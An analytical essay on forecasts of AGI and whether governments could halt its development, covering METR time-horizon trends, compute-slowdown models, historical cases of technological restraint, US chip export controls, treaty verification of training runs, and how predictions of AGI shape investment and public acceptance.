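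Researchers also dispute how much the measurements show about AI's abilities. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do every job, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to score. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current doubling time, that error would move any predicted date by only about four months.

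In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious problem by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI's performance on real work would lag about 18 months behind the benchmark estimates. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and if so, adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

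| Forecast | What it holds fixed | What it averages over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Science continues without major disruption | Funding, research priorities and milder regulation | Whether anyone uses the machines |
| Forecasting Research Institute's dates, 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Any policies that still allow AGI this century | Systems that companies build but may not sell |
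| Metaculus question | Nothing | Everything people might do, including a halt | Systems that nobody announces |
| METR's trend, extended into the future | In effect, growth continues at its recent rate | Nothing | Changes in budgets or laws, including a halt |

### Dates with and without a slowdown

A forecaster could answer the policy question more directly by giving one date with a halt and another without. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come close to doing this. They treat METR's time horizon, Y, as depending on the computing power used to train a model, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

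Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra computing power speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. If computing power grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, and both computing power and time horizons have grown at constant rates, it follows that:

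growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (E + C)

The constant c comes from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If the growth of computing power halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of computing power. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

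Under OpenAI's spending plans, the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. In the model, AI then reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled faster since the forecast was made, which makes even 2029 look late, but the comparison still shows how much a date can depend on one assumption about investment.

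The slowdown in this example comes from a company's budget, but the equations would be the same if a treaty limited computing power. One reader of Amodei's essay estimated the delay from a freeze by assuming that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. A freeze that also covered experiments would gradually slow that improvement, so the delay would be longer than the reader estimated.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do most of the research themselves and improve algorithms without more computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that continues, a limit on computing power would delay progress by less than the equations imply. Mowshowitz calculates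 that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, but he also writes, "We could stop the labs." These statements are consistent because the extrapolation assumes that nobody stops them.

*AI 2027*, an influential scenario from April 2025, has two endings, one in which the leading American company races ahead and one in which it slows down. Superintelligence arrives in both, because people in the second slow down only to make it safer. The scenario therefore does not forecast what would happen under a lasting halt.

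To find out what forecasters believe about a halt, a survey would have to ask how likely AGI is by a given year if the leading states enforce a ban on large training runs from a stated date, and how likely it is if they don't. It would also have to specify that governments imposed the ban for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, since forecasters might otherwise picture a ban that came only after progress had stalled.

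Even forecasters with a good record might answer such questions badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is a reason to take their views on the technology seriously. But governments did not try to halt AI in 2025, so the results couldn't test the respondents' beliefs about a halt.

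### Bostrom's "if"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much broader prediction, with no date, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture says that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By this conjecture, if AGI is possible and provides such a capability, humanity will eventually obtain it unless those efforts effectively cease.

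The conjecture applies unless all research stops, so it doesn't rule out a future without AGI. But this offers little support to campaigners for a halt, because the condition concerns research in general. If governments banned AGI for good while chemistry, medicine and the rest of computer science carried on, the conjecture would still imply that humanity would eventually get the capabilities AGI offers, either because the ban failed or because some other technology provided them.

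Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have, even though research continued. A successful permanent ban on AGI could be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming their conclusion.

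The conjecture also doesn't include a timeline. It would be consistent with AGI next year, or with a ban that lasted 300 years and then collapsed. The conjecture is very hard to test, because a defender can always say that someone will develop a missing technology later.

### Rival views of technological history

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history that technical knowledge can't settle. The paper divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Some transformationalists consider this change inevitable, while others, including Bostrom, consider it only likely. Some sceptics accept long-range forecasting but expect slower growth, and others think nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

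Their best example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil believes that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. Modis replies that anything subject to competition eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks like exponential growth, so the same data can support either view.

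Both methods have produced wrong forecasts. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. A century later, Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72%, but the share in the United States has since reached about 92%.

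Fisher and Severini reduce the dispute to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up or slow down. None of these is about whether people might decide to stop. That decision enters only through other assumptions, such as science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's claim that people would do whatever it took to be first to build superintelligent machines. Fisher and Severini point out that this is a claim about human society, and that Vinge added it only in 1993, ten years after he first called a technological singularity inevitable.

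Their argument is persuasive about predictions that stretch from the Big Bang to the end of the century. It is less persuasive in claiming that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Progress could level off and still produce AGI, as long as it levelled off above human ability. Some of the disagreement is also about technical matters on which new evidence has since appeared.

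In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, which grew to as much as 27 hours within 20 months. The survey is now a poor guide to what AI researchers should expect, although the progress did not come purely from scale, because developers also changed their methods. The question was also narrower than a forecast of AGI, because it held the methods fixed. Respondents could doubt that the methods of 2025 would be enough and still expect researchers to find better ones.

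## Whether governments and companies could stop AGI

These forecasts don't give the chance of AGI under a halt, so people who disagree about whether it could be stopped argue from the history of other technologies and the current supply of chips. They often confuse the question of whether a halt would last with whether governments would ever impose one.

### What people have declined to build

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, rely partly on simultaneous inventions, which show little about whether a halt could work because nobody was trying to prevent them. Failed bans are more relevant. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries grew up elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. But Britain was trying to keep an advantage for itself, so every other country had a reason to welcome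 the smugglers. A halt that all the leading states wanted would face less opposition.

Grace lists technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, gene editing, geoengineering, nuclear power and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. So caution can outweigh a very large benefit for decades. But many of her examples were only slowed. Nuclear power and fracking, for example, are working industries.

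Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected many more cases of technological restraint, in which people decide not to develop or use a technology that they could have and that offers some advantage. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Elsewhere Maas counts about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more investigation.

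Some of these cases have little to do with AGI. Cost helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas says electric cars lost their early share of the American market because drivers came to see petrol engines as more masculine, but one reader suspected the real reason was poor batteries. The most relevant cases are those in which people gave up a technology because it was dangerous, even though they expected it to work and give them a large advantage. Maas thinks concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few of his cases.

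### Cloning, nuclear weapons and encryption

Mechanize claims that people can't refuse a technology that offers quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. Human cloning, nuclear weapons and 1990s encryption test different parts of that claim.

| | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Uncertain, and decades away | Overwhelming military power, at once | Secure messages and payments, at once |
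| Substitutes | Ordinary reproduction, education and recruitment | None, except the protection of a nuclear-armed ally | Weaker encryption, which is easier to break |
| Who restrained whom | Governments restrained their own scientists | States restrained themselves and one another | The US government restrained American developers |
| How long it lasted | About a generation so far | Decades so far in most countries that considered a bomb, though nine states have one | Under five years |

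Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, without any explicit agreement among them, even though both might make them more competitive. Mechanize's founders reply, fairly, that the advantage would come too slowly to tempt anyone. A country that cloned its best scientists today would wait about 25 years for results, and could recruit foreign scientists in the meantime. Cloning therefore refutes the claim that people build whatever they can, but it is weak evidence that they would hold back from a technology that would bring an advantage within months.

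A scientist in China used the gene-editing technique CRISPR on babies despite a ban, and the authorities imprisoned him. The ban failed to prevent the births, but it survived because a few edited children gave nobody an advantage that other countries felt they had to match. A single successful violation of a halt on AGI would mean that AGI had been built, and it could give the violator such an advantage.

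Nuclear weapons resemble AGI much more closely in what they offer. Yet by Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's rule. Some of the states that gave up could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, but Sweden and Switzerland, which Borretti mentions, belonged to no military alliance.

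However, most of this restraint limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. It did not stop the United States from building the first bomb or the Soviet Union from building the second. Non-proliferation can do a great deal of good even if nine countries get the bomb, but a halt on AGI fails if anyone builds the first AGI. A model is also easier to copy than a bomb. A state that has built one bomb needs more plutonium or enriched uranium for the next, so inspectors can limit its arsenal by tracking the material. A company that has trained a model, or a thief who has stolen it, can copy it at almost no cost.

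The US government tried to control encryption and clearly failed. It classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for the authorities to decode messages. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They also say the government prosecuted developers, but its best-known investigation, of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, ended in 1996 without charges. The government was acting alone, and encryption programs were small, ran on ordinary computers, and could be written by foreign programmers.

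A trained AI model is like encryption software because anyone who has the file can copy it and send it abroad. Training a very large model is more like enriching uranium, since it takes scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and a site that is hard to hide. The encryption case is therefore good evidence that governments couldn't recall models companies have already published, but poor evidence that they couldn't prevent the training of more powerful ones.

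### Missing records

Technologies that nobody built leave few records, so any count of past successes and failures at stopping a technology is likely to be biased. Maas notes that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control but largely forget weapons that were never built. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if the people who abandoned it thought it would.

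Suppose people considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 40 and deliberately gave up 60. If historians know about all 40 that people built but only ten of the 60 they gave up, they will find that people built 80% of the technologies on record, twice the true figure.

Maas's list has the opposite bias. He collected cases that looked like restraint and has no matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to prevent, so even 160 sound cases would not provide a success rate. Some of the abandoned technologies might have been impossible, in which case nobody gave up much. And a ban that has held for 30 years could still fail next year. History can show that people sometimes refuse powerful technologies, but not how likely they are to succeed in refusing AGI.

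Maas thinks people should be less pessimistic about restraint, but not highly optimistic about it for AI. States and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time, had uncertain results and earned nothing along the way, especially when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. But AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next.

### Whether history converges

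In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes Mechanize's claim that separate civilisations arrive at the same technologies. Mechanize's founders give the wheel as an example, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and didn't use them for transport. Some historians say this was because the Aztecs lacked suitable animals. Drago replies that they could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs.

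Drago is right that a society can go without a useful technology for centuries, but doing so is easier when no rival has it. The peoples of the Americas lost that protection when Europeans arrived. A single country that gave up AGI would be similarly exposed if its rivals built it, but a worldwide halt, if it held, would leave no outside rival.

He also accuses Mechanize of holding a position that nothing could refute, because its founders can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. The complaint is fair if the founders judge the advantage only afterwards. They could answer it by stating in advance what counts as decisive, but they would then have to explain why many states gave up nuclear weapons programmes.

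Drago's best example of human control is renewable energy, which became competitive with fossil fuels because governments and investors supported it long before it was profitable. But this is steering, and it fits Mechanize's rule quite well, because people found it easier to move away from coal once they had a substitute. Drago hopes that AI that assists workers can similarly substitute for AI that replaces them. That might reduce the demand for AGI, but some companies would still want to build it.

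Two colleagues in an AI safety group also debated Mechanize's essay in 2025. One argued that history can take different paths because a few people and events have enormous effects. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there because Chinese has thousands of characters.

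The other replied that useful technologies come back. Cornelius Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, and navies eventually used submarines in combat, though it took almost two centuries. Digital type now handles Chinese characters easily. On this view, automation is bound to come unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation, and people can decide only who controls it and who benefits.

Both may be right, because they are thinking of different periods. The submarine arrived after a delay of two centuries, which supports the claim that useful technologies come eventually, but campaigners for a halt would welcome an equally long delay to AGI. Neither movable type nor the submarine is strong evidence about whether a ban would work, because practical difficulties caused their delays.

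### The arms-race objection

Many people accept that a worldwide halt might work but expect a partial one to make things worse. Grace reports this objection as Scott Alexander described it. Campaigners for AI safety have the most influence in the United States, so they would mainly slow down American companies. Developers elsewhere would then reach the most powerful AI first, and what happened next would depend on their competence and values. Public criticism would also discourage the more careful companies and leave AI development to reckless ones.

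The strength of this objection depends on how long a country could pause before others overtook it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making others comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

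Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates a longer lead for a country that pauses alone. In this model, the follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through what it learns from the leader, whose capability is F:

growth of F_B = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress this way. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound because copying is easier than being first.

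On either estimate, the United States could pause for some months without losing its lead, but a unilateral pause could not prevent AGI for long. The objection is much weaker against a halt that includes China and everyone else who might catch up, as long as each party can tell whether the others are complying.

### Few companies and scarce chips

Borretti thinks the AI industry is too concentrated for its success to be inevitable. He notes that there are few companies, that their costs are enormous, and that they have little political power to resist regulation. He also notes that so few researchers can advance the frontier that they keep moving between the same laboratories. Drago adds that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. Governments would have far fewer people to watch than they did with encryption.

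Computing power is concentrated too. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that the working chips at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, though two others, including Huawei's site at Wuhu, probably match or slightly exceed it.

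Their method also matters for whether a halt would hold. They bought commercial satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs, and worked out how much power the buildings could use. In one image, coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning. Outsiders therefore don't need anyone's permission to find a large data centre and tell that it is running. But the estimate of the buildings' computing power ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and no satellite image can show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

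China's shortage will probably last for some years. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in fast memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

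The shortage also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. So governments can affect who has the chips, but a single government could quickly undo the effect.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies had been using these chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, said the new rule was meant to stop them from getting around the existing limits this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data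 centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could end up elsewhere. The first controls date from October 2022, so the remote route stayed at least partly open for four years. A halt to AGI development would probably have similar gaps.

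Early reports suggest that the pressure is partly working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI has already fallen behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced δ, in Gan's terms, by getting better at preventing distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one).

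But Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, the chip shortage has not stopped it from finding ways to do more with fewer chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag matters a great deal in a race, but it would only delay AGI in China, and the controls do nothing to stop AGI in the United States.

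### What a treaty would verify

A treaty could restrict everyone at once. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is more detailed. It aims to prevent superintelligence, but would stop progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could do its own checks.

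| What the treaty would limit | Proposed rule | How states would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations; approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors with access to the chips, and later tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves |
| Existing chips | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers |
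| New chips | Tracking from the factory onwards | Monitoring of the few companies that can make them |
| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections | Interviews and whistleblowers |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, which was already public when they wrote, took about four times the maximum compute. The limit on unmonitored chips is nearly 50 times lower than the threshold in the American rule on remote access. A halt has to cover small users if enough of them could combine their chips, while a rule meant to keep Chinese companies behind can ignore them.

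The treaty needs inspectors inside data centres because large sites can compute so quickly. Assuming an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, all the working chips at Horinger would take under three and a half hours, and Colossus 2 would take about 15 minutes. Real training runs are less efficient, but an annual visit to a large site would still clearly be useless, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing all the time.

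*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends making violations so difficult that, for example, a forbidden training run would take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. This standard is sensible because a government with enough money and spies could probably hide a few chips from any inspector, but the treaty would still succeed if those chips were too few to matter.

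### How a halt would wear out

The number of chips that matters would fall as researchers found better methods. One reader of Amodei's essay assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a hundredfold obstacle would disappear in a little over four years, and a training run just under the treaty's limit would then achieve what now takes 10²⁶ operations. If a ban on research cut the improvement to 30% a year, the same obstacle would last 17 or 18 years. How long the obstacle lasts therefore depends largely on whether governments can restrict research as well as chips.

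*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments and companies might stop AGI. Researchers usually need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor the chips and interview the researchers. But the paper also expects AI to automate much of the research. If hardly anyone knows about a project, inspectors can't rely on a whistleblower, though they could still look for the chips running the automated researchers. Research into training models across many scattered sites would be especially dangerous because it could defeat the inspections, so states might ban it.

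Scher and colleagues accept that their limits might have to change. In 2025 they thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it. AI has advanced a great deal since then. With every year that passes without a halt, there are more chips to find and better methods in circulation, so a treaty that would have worked in 2025 might need lower limits or more intrusive inspections by 2027.

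Published models would be even harder to control. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the growing use abroad of Chinese models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are free to download. No treaty could recall copies already downloaded. People could still adapt them with modest computing power, and might use them to search for better algorithms. They would still need chips to run the models on a large scale, and a published model that isn't AGI doesn't become AGI by spreading. But with each release, a secret project could start from a more capable model.

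A halt would need controls on model weights as well as chips, and would work best if it began before anyone published a model close to AGI. The American rule instead formally removed a 2025 export control on some weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce.

### Whether governments would agree

Even a treaty that would work needs governments to sign it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't yet exist. Gan points out that rivals have made difficult agreements before, such as those to limit nuclear arms and phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, when they could check each other's compliance. Agreement is also easier when few countries are involved and they have a lot to lose together, as the United States and China would.

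Gan then asks when keeping such an agreement would be in both countries' interests. Each gains from a pause because the risk of catastrophe falls, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can deter cheating if it would reveal the cheating in time for the other country to respond. The agreement can last as long as this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

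In Gan's example, the agreement lasts only 18.9 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The agreement breaks down when that time falls below about 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to begin. A plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls for a five-year pause.

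Gan's figures are illustrative, and a treaty could change them. A pause that also barred both sides from adding chips would keep the time from shrinking. The assumptions about what governments want are more doubtful. The example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without a pause. A government that put the chance at 1% would gain much less from a pause and might not want to pay for the inspections. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, both countries may still end up racing.

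Chip controls could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's chip shortage would therefore make it safer for the United States to sign. But China might object that a pause would keep it in second place, and ask for chips or other concessions in return.

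### Evidence of slowing and evidence of stopping

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. The effects of the American chip controls are evidence that governments can affect the pace of AI. They show little about whether governments could prevent AGI, because the United States was restraining a rival while its own companies advanced quickly. For the same reason, China's continued progress doesn't show that a halt, which nobody has yet tried, would fail.

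Good evidence that people could stop AGI would require rules that covered every leading developer. Under those rules, the largest training runs would have to stop growing for several years, and the best models, including small ones that the rules allowed, would have to stop improving. An absence of visible violations wouldn't be enough, because a well-hidden project would look the same from outside as no project. Governments could test the inspectors by staging secret training runs and measuring how many the inspectors caught, and how quickly. The United States and China could try this at a few data centres before either agreed to a halt.

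Other results would support the view that AGI can't be stopped. The clearest would be a model that matched the best models of the day but was trained with far less computing power than any limit inspectors could enforce. Another would be the discovery that a country had run a large secret site for years while inspectors were looking for it.

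## Whether predicting AGI makes people accept it or build it

Governments are more likely to agree to a halt if the public wants one. Critics such as O'Sullivan think constant predictions of AGI weaken opposition to it and help bring it about. Investors and engineers who hear that AGI is coming may join the effort to build it, while other people may resign themselves to it or even come to like the idea. The evidence about investors and engineers is mostly what a few of them have said about their motives. The evidence about the public comes mostly from experiments on elections, tuition fees and speed limits.

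### Predictions that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave a name to beliefs that come true because people act on them. In his definition, which Biggs (2011) quotes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, people begin with "a false definition of the situation" and then behave in a way that makes it true. For example, if depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

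It is hard to tell whether predictions of AGI meet this definition, because nobody knows whether AGI would have come without them. Under a looser, more useful definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling to the extent that people's response to it makes the outcome more likely, and self-defeating to the extent that their response makes it less likely. In the 1970s chemists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments later phased those chemicals out, and the worst of the damage never happened. Campaigners for a halt hope their warnings about superintelligence will be self-defeating in the same way.

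A forecaster can affect the outcome and still be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of AGI depends on the probability f that a trusted forecaster publishes:

Chance of AGI = 0.6 + 0.25 × f

If forecasts of AGI encourage people to build it, its chance might be 60% when a forecaster announces that it will never come and 85% when the forecaster announces that it is certain. Both announcements would be wrong. If the chance rises linearly with the forecast, the only accurate forecast is 80%, since 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. If forecasts alarm people instead, the chance might be 0.9 − 0.5 × f, where f is the forecast probability, and the accurate forecast would be 60%. Publishing that forecast would make the chance of AGI 60%, rather than the 90% it would be if the forecaster announced that AGI would never come.

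In the weighted sum, extra money and talent raise the chance of AGI if there is no halt, while public resignation lowers the chance of a halt. How much resignation matters depends on how likely a halt was to begin with. In the earlier invented example where a halt works, the forecast would barely change if the chance of a halt fell from 5% to zero, but it would rise by nearly 40 percentage points if that chance fell from 50% to 5%.

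### Money and talent

Some sociologists study how promises about a technology affect the people who might develop it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on this work, including research by Harro van Lente and colleagues. They found that shared expectations unite researchers, companies and investors around a vision and make them compete to achieve it. Technologies with vague uses attract a wider range of hopes than narrowly defined ones, so their supporters can recover more easily from a disappointment. If one approach to AGI fails, for instance, a company can promise the same benefits from another.

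Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation that are too vague and distant for anyone to check now. This lets companies keep attracting money and attention for years. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain deep hype about AGI, including what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks warnings of extinction also contribute, because they make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable and present its builders as the guardians of humanity.

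The evidence consists of statements by industry leaders and the sums investors have paid. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up. But Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't test whether predictions of AGI caused these investments. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months before the Microsoft announcement, so investors may have been paying for a popular product. A better test would compare companies with similar products, only some of which promised AGI.

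Some of the promises are also easier to check than the idea of deep hype suggests. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes Hassabis as saying in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". In September 2024 Altman spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and 3,000 days from then is late 2032. People can judge both predictions fairly soon if they can agree on definitions. Belsunces Gonçalves also treats AGI as technically infeasible, which is harder to believe now that AI models can complete software tasks that take people 27 hours.

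A prediction can attract money and still not come true, as the failure of the Strategic Computing Initiative showed. Investment can speed up AGI only if AGI is possible and the money goes into methods that work.

The histories of particular companies are better evidence that predictions, and even warnings, have drawn people into building AGI. The main examples are Thiel's and Tallinn's early investments and Altman's statement that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founding. The investments are documented, but the evidence for the reasons behind them is mostly testimony. People don't always know why they made a decision, and a founder looking back may prefer to credit an idea rather than the hope of profit.

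An email that Altman sent to Musk in May 2015 is stronger evidence, because he wrote it before they founded OpenAI. It became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His belief that AI was unstoppable was part of his stated reason for building it. The email doesn't show who or what had convinced him, or whether AGI will come sooner because he acted on that belief.

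Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI doesn't make him a supporter of AGI either. A geologist who reports finding gold may start a gold rush while hoping nobody digs up the valley. Critics can fairly say that people who warn about AGI should consider who else will hear them, but they can't infer what someone wanted from the effects of their warning.

Predictions and warnings about AGI probably helped to start OpenAI and to bring DeepMind some of its early money. Their effect on the pace of progress toward AGI is much less clear, since other people might have founded similar companies a little later. They may also matter less to investors now than in 2015, because AI companies now have products and customers, so investors have a reason to fund better models whether or not they expect AGI.

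### Coming to like what seems likely

If predictions make the public more accepting of AGI, it may be partly because people adjust their wishes to their expectations. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this idea in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). "Sour grapes" refers to Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were not worth having, and "sweet lemons" to deciding that something unwelcome but likely is not so bad.

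In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, attributed to experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The forecasts ranged from Al Gore winning by 51% to 43% to George W. Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's election would be on a scale from 1 to 9. Republicans and Democrats tended to rate a candidate's election as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he was from the other party, though the evidence was weak for Democrats' ratings of Bush. The forecasts had no clear effect on people who supported neither party.

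In the other study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a tuition change, which was either a rise or a cut and either very large or very small. The students rated how desirable the change would be for them on a scale from 1 to 15. They rated large changes, including rises, as more desirable when the change was more likely, but likelihood made no clear difference to their ratings of small changes.

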